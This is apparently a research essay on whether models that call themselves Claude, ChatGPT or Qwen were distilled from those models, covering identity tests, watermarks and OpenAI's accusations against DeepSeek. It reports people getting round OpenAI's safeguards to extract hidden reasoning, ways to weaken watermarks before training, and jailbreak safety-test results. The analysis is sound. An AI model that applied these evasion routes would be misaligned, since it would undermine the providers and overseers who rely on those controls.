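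Contamination could also lead a model to say it is ChatGPT or Claude, since chatbots introduce themselves in many of the conversations people post online. iFlytek's explanation and most of Moonshot's are of this kind.

The third explanation is that the developer did too little to teach the model its own name, so the model claims to be whichever AI assistant is most prominent in its training data. A commenter on the March survey wrote that models trained on text from before 2022, and then fine-tuned without a name, sometimes claim to be Siri or Alexa, even though they were presumably not distilled from either.

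These explanations can all be true of one model. Missing identity training explains why a model doesn't give its own name, and the other two explain where the borrowed name came from. The table suggests that gaps in identity training matter a lot. Tencent's model gave its correct name in 98% of answers in Simplified Chinese and under 1% in French, as one would expect if Tencent had taught the name mainly in Chinese. DeepSeek's models also differ, with ZenMux recording the correct name in 96.6% of answers from V4 Flash and 8.4% from V4.1 Flash.

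American models have had the same weakness. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash did not clearly recognize their own identity, and were more easily confused about whether they were Claude than about whether they were each other. Four reasoning models did much better, giving the right model family in 314 of 320 trials.

How much alignment transfers depends heavily on which explanation is correct. If a developer trained a model on hundreds of thousands of Claude's answers, the model may have picked up Claude's manner and, if the prompts elicited them, its refusals. A model trained on scattered conversations from the web would pick up less of either. A model that says "Claude" only because the name is familiar may have picked up nothing else from Claude.

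A correct name doesn't rule out distillation, as Fudan's MOSS shows. Kimi K2.5 often said it was Claude, while K2.6 almost always gives its correct name, but Moonshot could have made that change with identity training alone, without altering anything else the model had learned.

### Western models that name Chinese ones

A model that gives another model's name as its own was not necessarily distilled from it, since Google and Anthropic models have also identified themselves as Chinese ones. In 2023, a user reported that Google's Gemini-Pro, when asked in Chinese, claimed to be Wenxin, the chatbot of the Chinese search company Baidu. Li and colleagues list this case and another involving Bard, Google's earlier chatbot. When a user asked in Chinese whether Baidu had developed it, Bard said yes and denied that Google had. It gave the same answer after the user switched to English.

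The Bard case began with a leading question, and models sometimes say yes to those. When *who do llms self identify as* asked models "Are you X?" about ten real chatbots, Qwen was the false identity they accepted most often, while almost none accepted Llama or Mistral. But Claude also misidentifies itself when the question is neutral. When asked its name in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered ChatGPT, and when asked which company had developed it, it answered DeepSeek.

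Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, 2026, and within hours users found that it sometimes called itself Qwen when they asked in Chinese what model it was. Some accused Anthropic of distilling Alibaba's model, three months after Anthropic had accused Chinese companies of the same kind of thing. *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?* (Gjorgjievski, 2026) blamed contamination from Chinese web text, possibly combined with resellers who sold access to "Claude" but passed the questions to Qwen. Resellers can't fully explain the errors, because the follow-up survey also found them through Anthropic's own API, at about the same rate as through Amazon's service.

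Gjorgjievski also argued that the answers varied too much for distillation, since a real distillation fingerprint "would likely fail the same way every time". That is doubtful. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes gave its own name in Beyer's test, but this doesn't rule out distillation, because chatbot output is partly random and a student model trained on text containing both its own name and another model's can produce either.

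When a model's wrong answers mostly give the same name, that name is still informative. In the follow-up survey, 95% to 100% of the wrong names from Kimi K2, K2-0905 and K2.5 were Claude. Perceptron Mk1 gave wrong names in 88% of its answers but spread them over more than a dozen identities, which suggests it has no settled name. The American OLMo models consistently named ChatGPT, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged part of OLMo 3's preference data. So in at least one documented case, a consistent wrong name points to a company whose model contributed to the training.

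Claude misidentifies itself mostly in response to Chinese prompts, variously as Qwen, DeepSeek or ChatGPT, which fits contamination from the Chinese web. Kimi K2.5 consistently called itself Claude in English. This difference makes distillation more plausible for Kimi than for Claude, but Moonshot's explanation also predicts that Kimi would consistently name Claude, because recent coding text would favour that name. Fame also makes some names more likely. In *STEMMA* (2026), which used adversarial prompts, models that named the wrong company mostly chose Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

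### Whether different outputs rule out distillation

Li and colleagues thought they could decide between the explanations by comparing the models' writing. If a model writes quite differently from the one it claims to be, they reasoned, it did not copy that model, and the false claim is a hallucination. They had the models answer questions from HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers, and measured how often each model used nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. The distance between two models is

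d(p, q) = √ Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the two models' figures for part of speech i. Two versions of GPT-2 were only 0.9 apart. The models that misidentified themselves differed significantly from the models they named, and Li and colleagues concluded that hallucination was the cause.

This is good evidence against relabelling, because ChatGPT under a new label would still use nouns and verbs in the same proportions, but it is poor evidence against distillation. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a million answers of equal length, 50,000 of them from ChatGPT, and nouns make up 25% of the words in ChatGPT's answers and 29% in the rest. The mixture is then 28.8% nouns, so a student model that matched it perfectly would show almost no resemblance to ChatGPT on this measure. Yet if a few hundred of ChatGPT's answers gave its name, and no other answers in the training data dealt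 with identity, the student could well learn to say "I am ChatGPT".

The comparison also lacked a model known to have trained on ChatGPT's text, such as BELLE. Li and colleagues checked their measure on versions of the same model, which shows that it can detect close relatives but not that it can detect models trained on another model's outputs. The results also varied with the questions used. DeepSeek and Yi-34B, from different Chinese companies, looked similar on one set and could differ significantly on another.

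*Forty Questions* (2026) describes a method that identifies which of 94 models gave a set of forty one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a color", with 92.5% accuracy. If nearly every model can be told apart from the others, the fact that a particular model can be told apart from ChatGPT is only weak evidence about its training data.

"Hallucination" is also not a separate explanation, because it describes a false answer without explaining where the name came from. Li and colleagues attribute the false answers to pretraining data that mentions many other models and to developers' failure to teach a model its identity during fine-tuning. This explanation combines contamination with missing identity training, and their test cannot show whether some of the text came from direct queries instead.

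## Tests of how closely one model resembles another

A model that has learned its own name will usually give it when asked, whatever else it trained on. Researchers have tried to get around this with adversarial prompts, which push a model away from its trained answers, and have also compared different models' answers to ordinary questions. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used both methods in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*. Most of them worked at Chinese institutions, and they wanted developers to rely less on each other's models and publish more about their training.

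### Adversarial questions about identity

Lee and colleagues began with 50 questions about a model's origins, 25 in English and 25 translations. A program embedded them in misleading scenarios, kept the versions that worked and varied them over several rounds. GPT-4o mini then compared each answer with a list of facts about the model. The loose score is the share of answers that contradicted those facts in any way. The strict score counts only answers in which the model claimed to be something else, such as Claude or GPT. The hard score also excludes prompts containing identity-related words, which could have suggested the answer.

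DeepSeek-V3's loose, strict and hard scores were 0.34, 0.25 and 0.07. By the strict score, it claimed a false identity in a quarter of the attempts, but most of those claims apparently followed a prompt that already mentioned such names. Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus and Alibaba's Qwen-Max-0919 also gave many suspicious answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none. When the researchers checked samples by hand, they agreed with 96% to 100% of the strict cases GPT-4o mini had flagged, so the counts are fairly accurate.

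It is less clear that the counts measure distillation. Microsoft's Phi-4, which Lee and colleagues describe as explicitly designed for GPT distillation, did not get the highest score. Most of its answers named Microsoft as its maker, sometimes together with OpenAI, and the judge did not count these as errors. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had a strict score of 0.288, higher than DeepSeek-V3's. The false names in its answers most likely came from chatbot text on the web.

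*STEMMA*, by Krishna and Jain, tested 16 newer models with 12 handwritten prompts, three of which included images. Each prompt hid a question about the model's identity inside another task. The researchers ran ten conversations per prompt. If the answer was evasive, a Gemini model could follow up as many as three times, more directly each time. A stronger Gemini model judged the result. The strict rate is the share of conversations in which the tested model directly claimed a wrong identity, and the lenient rate adds claims that were hedged or part of a role-play.

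MiniMax-M2.5, from the Chinese company MiniMax, had the highest strict rate at 82%, and its lenient rate was 96%. The next highest strict rates were 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus and 66% for Step 3.5 Flash. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and Meta's Llama 3.3 were near zero. Step 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 gave false names more often under these prompts than in response to the plain questions in *Some models don’t identify with their official name*.

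Some of that increase may come from guessing. Prompting a model to tell a story about its origins can produce an invented origin, and Krishna and Jain acknowledge they could not rule out hallucination. There were also few prompts, so one that always worked on a model would add about 8 percentage points to its rate, or 11 for text-only models, which received nine prompts. The AI judge did not consistently separate direct claims from hedged ones, which affects the strict rates in particular. Krishna and Jain call their results "correlative" and say they are not concrete evidence of distillation.

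### Later versions that know their names

*STEMMA* reports that the rates fell quickly between versions. The strict rate dropped from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen 3.5-Plus to 14% for 3.6-Plus. MiniMax's rate fell by 20 points. Moonshot and Alibaba may have trained the later versions on less text from other companies' models, or may only have trained them more thoroughly to give their own names. Krishna and Jain tentatively attribute the drops to better identity training and stronger guardrails.

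In Lee and colleagues' results, the base version of Qwen2.5 72B had a strict score of 0.211, and the assistant that Alibaba made from it scored 0.000. The smaller Qwen2.5 models show the same pattern. These results suggest that identity training could explain the whole drop. The assistant keeps what the base model learned, except where later training changed it, and Alibaba evidently taught it its name without retraining from scratch on cleaner data. Lee and colleagues instead interpret the drop as a sign that base models are more heavily distilled.

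Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model, showed a similar change within days. On July 17, *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* (2026), a study from the research training program MATS, asked K3 directly who it was, and it answered "Claude" in 4 of 10 runs. On July 20 it gave its correct name in all 10 runs, and it never claimed to be Claude in 40 further samples across four conditions. The MATS researchers suspect a fix on Moonshot's servers. Three days is very little time to retrain a large model on different data, so K3 probably kept whatever else it had learned.

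Neither case shows what changed between K2.5 and K2.6. Finding out would require comparing both models with Claude on traits other than the name they give themselves, such as their wording or the requests they refuse. If K2.6 resembled Claude as much as K2.5 did on those traits, Moonshot probably changed only the name.

### Qwen-Max and Claude's refusals

Lee and colleagues make one claim directly about alignment, which is that Qwen-Max had "significantly absorbed Claude's safety alignment mechanisms". Their evidence is that Claude-related answers made up 32% of Qwen-Max-0919's strict cases, whereas the open Qwen2.5 models mostly mentioned GPT. Under adversarial prompting, Qwen-Max also tended to say first that it would not play a role and then introduce itself as Claude. Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded to such prompts in very similar words.

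This is better evidence than a name alone, because the name came with a way of declining. But Qwen-Max declined a harmless role-play about its identity. Lee and colleagues did not test whether it refused the same dangerous requests as Claude, or refused them as often. A model can reproduce the wording of a refusal without having Claude's judgment about when to use it. The word "mechanisms" is also stronger than a comparison of answers can support.

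Contamination could explain this case too, since people post their attempts to trick Claude online, and a posted refusal can contain both the name and the wording. The difference between Qwen-Max and the open Qwen models is some evidence against this. If Alibaba trained them on similar web text, they should have picked up similar names. But outsiders can't check how much their training data overlapped.

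### Similarity to GPT-4o

In their other test, Lee and colleagues gave models general prompts, math problems and prompts from ShareGPT. A language model then rated how similar each answer was to GPT-4o's in style, logical structure and content, from 1 (very dissimilar) to 5 (very similar). They also calculated simpler measures, including one based on how many two-word sequences the answers shared.

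| Model | Judged similarity to GPT-4o | Shared word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.628 | 0.213 |
| Doubao-Pro | 3.720 | 0.216 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.740 | 0.189 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 3.898 | 0.244 |
| Phi-4 | 4.045 | 0.277 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.102 | 0.220 |
| Qwen-Max-0919 | 4.174 | 0.252 |
| Earlier GPT-4o version | 4.240 | 0.269 |

On the judged scale, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max come close to the earlier version of GPT-4o, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign of distillation. The word pairs rank the models differently. Phi-4 is at the top, as expected of a model known to have learned from GPT, and DeepSeek-V3 is close to Doubao and below the French model Mistral. The judged score does capture logic as well as wording, as Lee and colleagues say, but two models that are both good at a task would probably use similar logic anyway.

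They checked the judged score by fine-tuning a small Qwen model on their evaluation data for three epochs, or passes through the data. On the general prompts, its similarity to the target answers was 3.554 after one epoch, 3.980 after two and 4.222 after three, so the score does rise as a model learns to copy. However, they tested the model on the same data they trained it on, so it could have memorized the answers. A company that distilled GPT-4o would have used other prompts, and this check doesn't show how much similarity would carry over to prompts the model wasn't trained on.

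The paper's own results allow a better check, although the paper doesn't use them this way. DeepSeek openly trained several small Llama and Qwen models on outputs from its reasoning model R1. On math problems, the Llama student with 70 billion weights scored 3.783 for similarity to R1, its actual teacher, and 3.757 for similarity to OpenAI's o1-preview. The Qwen student with 32 billion weights scored 3.770 and 3.653. Both students were closer to R1, but the differences are too small to identify the teacher reliably from these scores alone.

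R1 scored 4.679 for similarity to o1-preview, marginally above OpenAI's own o1-mini at 4.676. But the score can't simply measure whether one model trained on another's outputs, because models known to have been distilled from R1 scored almost a full point lower for similarity to R1. Without that comparison, R1's score would look like strong evidence that it learned from OpenAI's model.

### Kimi K3's resemblance to Claude and GPT

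The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt compared Kimi K3 with other models asked the same questions, which many identity tests don't do. In July 2026 he found that K3 called itself Claude in 7 of 48 answers. According to *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, the Qwen and GPT models he used as controls never did so in 48 answers each. If recent web text made every new model call itself Claude, Qwen should have done so too. But Moonshot said it had trained K2.5 on extra coding text from the web, and if it did the same for K3, the controls' training data may have contained less text about Claude.

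Most of K3's claims to be Claude came in response to a single phrasing of the question. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on how often a researcher uses that phrasing, and a test without it might have found almost no such claims.

Greenblatt also wrote the opening of K3's answer and let the model continue. K3 then produced dated identifiers such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which software developers use to select a version of Claude. Claude models never give these identifiers when talking about themselves, so K3 can't have learned them just by copying Claude's self-descriptions. Moonshot may have trained K3 on records of Claude's answers labeled with the version that wrote them. K3 may instead have learned the identifiers from public code, since any program that calls Claude may contain one. This evidence fits both deliberate distillation and Moonshot's earlier explanation for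 K2.5.

By the same account, K3's wording about its values resembled Claude's, but its hidden reasoning was closer in style to that of OpenAI's models. When the reasoning mentioned a creator K3 should avoid naming, it was OpenAI three times as often as Anthropic. If K3 did learn from other companies' models, it may have had more than one teacher, and a test that compares it only with Claude would miss this.

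The MATS researchers tested for Claude's style more directly by counting stock phrases and em-dashes in answers to scenarios that rewarded lying. Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened with a phrase like "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of its answers, K3 in 11%, and GPT-5.2 in none. Sonnet used no em-dashes, while GPT-5.2 used them in 92% of answers and K3 in 95%. K3 does not write like Sonnet on these markers, but the researchers picked the markers by hand and compared K3 with only one version of Claude. K3 might have learned from a different version.

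When the researchers told GLM-5.2, from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), that it was Claude, its use of the "direct with you" preface rose from 12% to 42% of answers. Its use of "I appreciate" rose from 11% to 61%, although Sonnet used that phrase in only 1%. GLM had learned an exaggerated version of Claude's style, which could come from Claude's answers or from the many people who discuss and imitate Claude online.

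*Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* (2026) collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from teachers including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, dropped every example that named a model or a lab, and fine-tuned open models on the rest. The students often began to identify as GPT or Claude anyway, presumably because their pretraining data contained enough text about both for them to connect a way of writing with a name. This result weakens an objection from a commenter on the MATS study, who doubted that careless distillation explained K3's claims because Moonshot could have automatically replaced "Claude" with "Kimi" in its data.

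This result makes a model's false name for itself somewhat better evidence that it has picked up another model's manner. It doesn't show where the manner came from, because a student model could also learn it from Claude's answers on the web.

### Why unrelated models resemble each other

Models can also resemble each other without either having learned from the other. On the math problems, Lee and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash a similarity to GPT-4o of 4.310, almost the same as the 4.312 they gave an earlier version of GPT-4o. Yet they list Gemini among the models with little distillation. Its score is probably high because there are only so many ways to write out a correct solution. Claude and DeepSeek-V3 also scored nearly the same on math, at 4.114 and 4.130, so DeepSeek's much closer resemblance to GPT-4o than Claude's came from the other prompts.

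Shared conventions affect practical advice too. Amplifying (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 the same 60 questions about software tools. In English, the models chose the same top tool 59% to 63% of the time. This agreement could arise without copying, because popular tools have more documentation and recommendations on the web, and all three companies presumably trained on much of this text.

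The same problem arises with personality. On seven of eight self-reported personality measures, the MATS researchers could not statistically distinguish K3 from Claude Sonnet 4.6. GLM-5.2 matched Sonnet almost as well. The researchers attribute these similarities to many companies aiming for the same type of well-behaved assistant. *who do llms self identify as* adds that as more chatbots appeared in the training data, models learned more specific types, including a DeepSeek-like one for Chinese text.

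Similarities between models are the most informative evidence of a shared source when they involve something arbitrary. Two assistants that both refuse to help build a bomb were probably given similar goals, but if they refuse in the same unusual sentence, they are more likely to share a source, though that source might be a public dataset.

### Planted fingerprints and watermarks

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) calls methods that infer a link between models from similar outputs "not always reliable". To rule out coincidence, the owner of the teacher model can plant an arbitrary pattern in the teacher's answers and look for it in the suspected student. A watermark is one such pattern, a slight preference for certain words in certain contexts that readers don't notice but a detector can measure.

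*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested whether a watermark survives distillation. The watermarked teacher wrote 512-token continuations of 40,000 short web passages, and the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the results. The student picked up the watermark. They also trained control students on text from the same teacher without the watermark. They had set the detector to give false alarms 1% of the time, but the rate for the control students was slightly higher. They therefore recommend including such students when setting the detector's threshold.

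Even if the false-alarm rate were exactly 1%, a company that tested one text sample from each of 100 unrelated models would expect one false alarm. Lee and colleagues' tests and *STEMMA* have no comparable error rate, because neither study measured how often its tests were wrong on a set of known students and non-students.

*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) gives a better idea of how much text a student needs to pick up a fingerprint. The fingerprint in this study appears in a model's answers to school math problems. Each student was trained on 1,000 of the model's answers, with a different share of math. The student with no math answers showed the fingerprint on 0 of 100 test questions, the student with 50 (5% of the data) on 57, and the student with 800 on 93. The threshold for detection was 22. None of the students showed the fingerprint on unrelated questions.

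If refusals transfer the way this fingerprint does, a student model must be trained on some of them, but a few dozen among a thousand answers could be enough. This is only an analogy, because refusal is a much broader behavior than a planted pattern in math answers. A model's name evidently transfers differently, because students in the identity experiment learned the name from ordinary answers that never mentioned it.

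These methods also depend on what the investigator can access. *Stemma: Induced Decision Regions Reveal LLM Provenance* (2026), which is unrelated to Krishna and Jain's study, describes a test that requires only text from the suspected model but also requires the source model's scores for possible next tokens. Anthropic could run this test with Claude as the source, but an outside researcher who sees only Claude's text could not. The test also assumes that the suspected model's developer has not altered the model to evade it. The teacher model's owner must add a watermark before the copying takes place, so a watermark can't reveal what Qwen-Max or Kimi K2.5 learned from text that had none.

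A developer could also weaken the watermark on purpose. *Watermark Basins* (2026), which tests for watermarks in students trained on a teacher's math reasoning, lists several things that weaken its test, including rewriting the teacher's text before training, further fine-tuning, and asking questions outside the subject of the distilled text. A company could have its own model rephrase Claude's answers, which could remove most of the watermark but keep Claude's choices about what to decline.

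## OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek distilled its models

Since January 2025, OpenAI has repeatedly accused DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company behind the V3 and R1 models, of distilling OpenAI's models. It has relied on records of who queried its models and what they asked. Outside researchers lack these records, and OpenAI has published very little of the evidence.

### From Microsoft's alert to the House committee's report

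According to Bloomberg News, security researchers at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, noticed in autumn 2024 that people they believed might be linked to DeepSeek were extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. Microsoft alerted OpenAI. DeepSeek released V3 that December and R1 in January 2025, so the timing is consistent with the accusation. But Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources and did not report what these people had asked or what they did with the answers.

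Like OpenAI's o1, R1 writes a long reasoning trace before it answers, and it came close to o1 on math and coding. Shortly after R1's release, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek was responsible. David Sacks, President Trump's AI and crypto czar, made a stronger claim on Fox News, citing "substantial evidence", but Fortune (2025) noted that he gave no details. Sacks was describing OpenAI's evidence, so his remark isn't independent confirmation.

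*DeepSeek Unmasked*, an April 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. The committee drew on a statement from OpenAI that was more specific than anything the company had told the press. OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had got around safeguards in its models to extract their reasoning, and had used the models to grade responses and to filter and transform training data.

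The grading claim bears most on alignment, but OpenAI did not specify what DeepSeek's employees used its models to grade. Developers also use models to check math solutions or tidy up code, and a grader used that way would pass on very little about tone or when to refuse.

### The February 2026 memo

OpenAI wrote to the same committee again on February 12, 2026. This time, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work and of using the results to train R1's successor. OpenAI also said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting past its defenses.

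According to a Reuters report in The News, a Pakistani newspaper, OpenAI said in the memo that it had observed accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" developing ways around its access restrictions, including third-party routers that hide where a request comes from. It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to query US models automatically and "obtain outputs for distillation". Unauthorized resellers of OpenAI's services were another route, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.

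These claims go further than those of January 2025 because they tie the activity to DeepSeek's own staff and describe it as ongoing. But the quoted passages don't include the number of accounts or queries, or any sample prompts. Anthropic did publish counts with its separate accusation later that month.

DeepSeek's staff also had a reason other than distillation to query OpenAI's models. DeepSeek has published safety tests comparing R1 with GPT-4o and o1, which required collecting those models' answers. OpenAI does not offer its services in mainland China, so an employee in Hangzhou might have had to disguise even the requests for a routine comparison. Masked traffic is therefore good evidence that someone broke OpenAI's access rules but weaker evidence of distillation. Benchmarking wouldn't explain attempts to extract hidden reasoning, however, and if OpenAI has prompts showing such attempts,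 its case is much stronger than the one it has made in public.

OpenAI warned that safeguards tend to get lost when someone copies a model's capabilities through distillation, according to the Taipei Times. This goes against the idea that distillation transfers alignment, but OpenAI did not support the warning with a test of any DeepSeek model. FDD describes "potential efforts" to override ChatGPT's safety features on chemical and biological weapons. If DeepSeek overrode those features and trained on the resulting outputs, its model would have learned from answers to questions ChatGPT would otherwise have refused, but FDD doesn't report that DeepSeek did either.

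Some later accounts stated the accusation as fact. At a committee hearing in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute testified that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack "to create its model R1". He added that DeepSeek had described in a paper how it used external data to improve R1. External data need not come from OpenAI, however. For example, DeepSeek has described taking programming problems from the contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder, and science questions from textbooks. The accusation has also spread to newer models. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relayed reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had trained on outputs from GPT-6 Astra.

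### What DeepSeek denies and what it concedes

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025). According to the paper, DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero directly from the base version of V3, without example answers to copy. A program rewarded R1-Zero when its final answer to a problem was right. Its score on AIME 2024, a math competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. By this account, the model learned through trial and error to check and revise its work.

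According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers told referees who asked about OpenAI that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the base model had learned from the web and so would have taken in any AI-generated text there.

In the paper's more exact supplement, the researchers write that they trained V3's base model only on "plain web pages and e-books", with no synthetic data (text that a model generated for training). They concede that some web pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the base model may have acquired knowledge indirectly. They make a narrower denial about OpenAI specifically, writing that they "did not intentionally include" synthetic data from OpenAI during the cooldown, the last phase of pretraining,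 when developers often switch to their best text.

R1 itself learned from several other kinds of material, which the supplement also describes:

| Training material | Origin, by DeepSeek's account | Traits it could shape |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text, 14.8 trillion tokens | Web pages and e-books, some containing OpenAI models' answers | General knowledge, some manner |
| Thousands of first reasoning examples | R1-Zero's traces, reworked by people and language models | Style of reasoning |
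| About 600,000 reasoning examples | An intermediate version of R1, keeping correct answers | Reasoning skill |
| About 200,000 other examples | DeepSeek-V3's pipeline and parts of its fine-tuning data | Manner, stated identity |
| Data for two reward models | Ranked responses "generated by models" | Helpfulness, safety refusals |

DeepSeek's statement to the referees covers the reasoning examples, and its statement about the cooldown covers pretraining, but neither directly covers the last two rows, which matter most for alignment. The 200,000 other examples include what DeepSeek calls "self-cognition", presumably questions about the model's own identity. They also reuse data from V3, which had called itself ChatGPT in most of Beyer's eight trials. DeepSeek had said that its own V2.5 wrote much of V3's non-reasoning data, but it has not said where V2.5 got its way of responding. For the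 reward models, the phrase "generated by models" doesn't identify which models wrote the responses. None of this is evidence that those datasets contained OpenAI's text, but DeepSeek could have taken some alignment from OpenAI even if its denials are entirely truthful.

The researchers also ran an experiment to show that a model can learn to reason without o1's traces. They chose Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model released in August 2024, a month before o1, so that its training data could not include o1 output. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own assistant version and 9.3% for GPT-4o. This is fairly good evidence that DeepSeek's method works without copying o1. It doesn't show that DeepSeek used only that method on R1, and the small model's score is far below R1-Zero's 77.9%.

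Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, told Scientific American that he couldn't be 100% sure DeepSeek hadn't trained R1 on OpenAI's examples. But other labs' attempts to replicate the recipe suggested to him that the recipe was probably good enough without them. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called DeepSeek's rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". However, DeepSeek has not published its training data, so the referees had to rely on its description.

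### Buying answers and finding them on the web

DeepSeek's defense depends on the difference between deliberate distillation and contamination. OpenAI makes a similar distinction. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026 about a later case, defines adversarial distillation as the "systematic and unauthorized use" of one model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another. This definition does not cover a crawler that picks up a ChatGPT answer from somebody's blog.

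The practical difference for alignment is that a developer who queries the teacher can decide how many refusals to collect, while a crawler collects whatever people happened to post.

ChatGPT text would probably influence a model's manner and refusals far more in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Fine-tuning comes later and teaches the model directly how to answer a user, and the same amount of text makes up a much larger share of the data. By the supplement's figures, R1's general fine-tuning examples came to about 250 million tokens. If all of that text had come from ChatGPT, it would have made up nearly 6% of R1's fine-tuning data, but the same amount would have been less than 0.002% of V3's pretraining data.

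Some cases fall in between. A developer can notice that some pages contain many good ChatGPT answers and keep them, or train on them several times. DeepSeek's researchers noticed such pages, and they don't report removing them. A developer can also buy data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying that it obtains proprietary datasets from third-party providers "through legally signed agreements". If a provider had used ChatGPT to write some of that data, DeepSeek could have trained on ChatGPT's output without querying OpenAI's models or knowing it had done so.

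### Terms of use and the charge of theft

As between OpenAI and the customer, OpenAI's terms of use say that the customer owns a model's output, and they assign the customer any rights OpenAI has in it. A customer can therefore publish ChatGPT's answers in a book, for example. But the terms forbid customers from using output to develop models that compete with OpenAI's.

If DeepSeek employees accepted these terms and the company then trained R1 on the answers, that would breach the contract. OpenAI could close the accounts and sue. To win damages, it would have to prove who was behind the accounts, that the answers were used in training, and how much it lost as a result. A contract also binds only those who agreed to it. Someone who downloads ChatGPT conversations from a public website has usually made no promise to OpenAI about how they will be used.

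Copyright infringement is a separate claim and looks harder to make. US copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), so text that ChatGPT wrote on its own probably has no copyright. If a user contributed enough for the text to be copyrighted, OpenAI's terms would leave the copyright with the user.

OpenAI might have a stronger claim under trade secret law for the reasoning traces it tries to hide. Ordinary answers are hardly secret once OpenAI has sold them to customers. But US trade secret law permits reverse engineering, and DeepSeek could argue that this includes prompting a model to reveal its reasoning. OpenAI could reply that using false identities and disguising traffic is misrepresentation, which the law does not permit. Laws against unauthorized computer access might also apply, but they would cover how DeepSeek got the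 answers, not whether it could train on them.

Whether distillation amounts to theft is an open legal question. FDD summarizes the memo as alleging that DeepSeek "had stolen" OpenAI's intellectual property, but the passages reporters quoted describe free-riding and circumvention. The House committee used the word "unlawful," but it is a political body, and its conclusion did not rest on a court ruling.

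Many people have responded that OpenAI did much the same thing first. It trained its models on books, journalism and web pages without asking most of the people who wrote them, and the New York Times sued it for this in December 2023. OpenAI's defense is fair use, a US legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI argued that American developers need this freedom to stay ahead of China.

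OpenAI can consistently defend its own training as fair use while objecting to DeepSeek's, because fair use is a defense to copyright claims and OpenAI mostly accuses DeepSeek of breaking its terms and evading its controls. This distinction is weaker than it sounds, since many websites' terms also forbid scraping. A broad reading of fair use would also make it harder for OpenAI to sue anyone for copyright infringement for training on ChatGPT's answers. Pointing to OpenAI's own training is a fair objection to its moral complaint about free-riding, but it has no bearing on whether DeepSeek did what OpenAI alleges.

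### Reasoning without the refusals

The public record makes it fairly likely that people at DeepSeek queried OpenAI's models in ways that OpenAI prohibits. Microsoft's reported alert and OpenAI's later statements support this, and DeepSeek's published denials address what it trained on, not who used OpenAI's accounts. DeepSeek also admits that it trained V3's base model on web data that included text generated by OpenAI's models. The record does not establish that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, or how much R1 would have gained from them. OpenAI could help resolve these questions by publishing sample prompts and query counts, and DeepSeek could help by opening its fine-tuning data to an auditor.

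OpenAI's accusation is mainly about reasoning ability. Even if it is entirely correct, a reasoning trace for a competition problem contains no refusals or political opinions to copy.

DeepSeek's own safety tests fit this. Its researchers put unsafe questions to several models, first on their own and then with jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to trick a model into answering. They drew the jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232 templates. A language model then classified each response as safe, unsafe or rejected.

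| Model | Rejected, plain question | Rejected, with jailbreak | Unsafe, plain question | Unsafe, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 50.4% | 79.8% | 9.0% | 12.1% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 17.1% | 57.3% | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.1% | 8.9% | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.6% | 1.9% | 25.2% | 85.9% |

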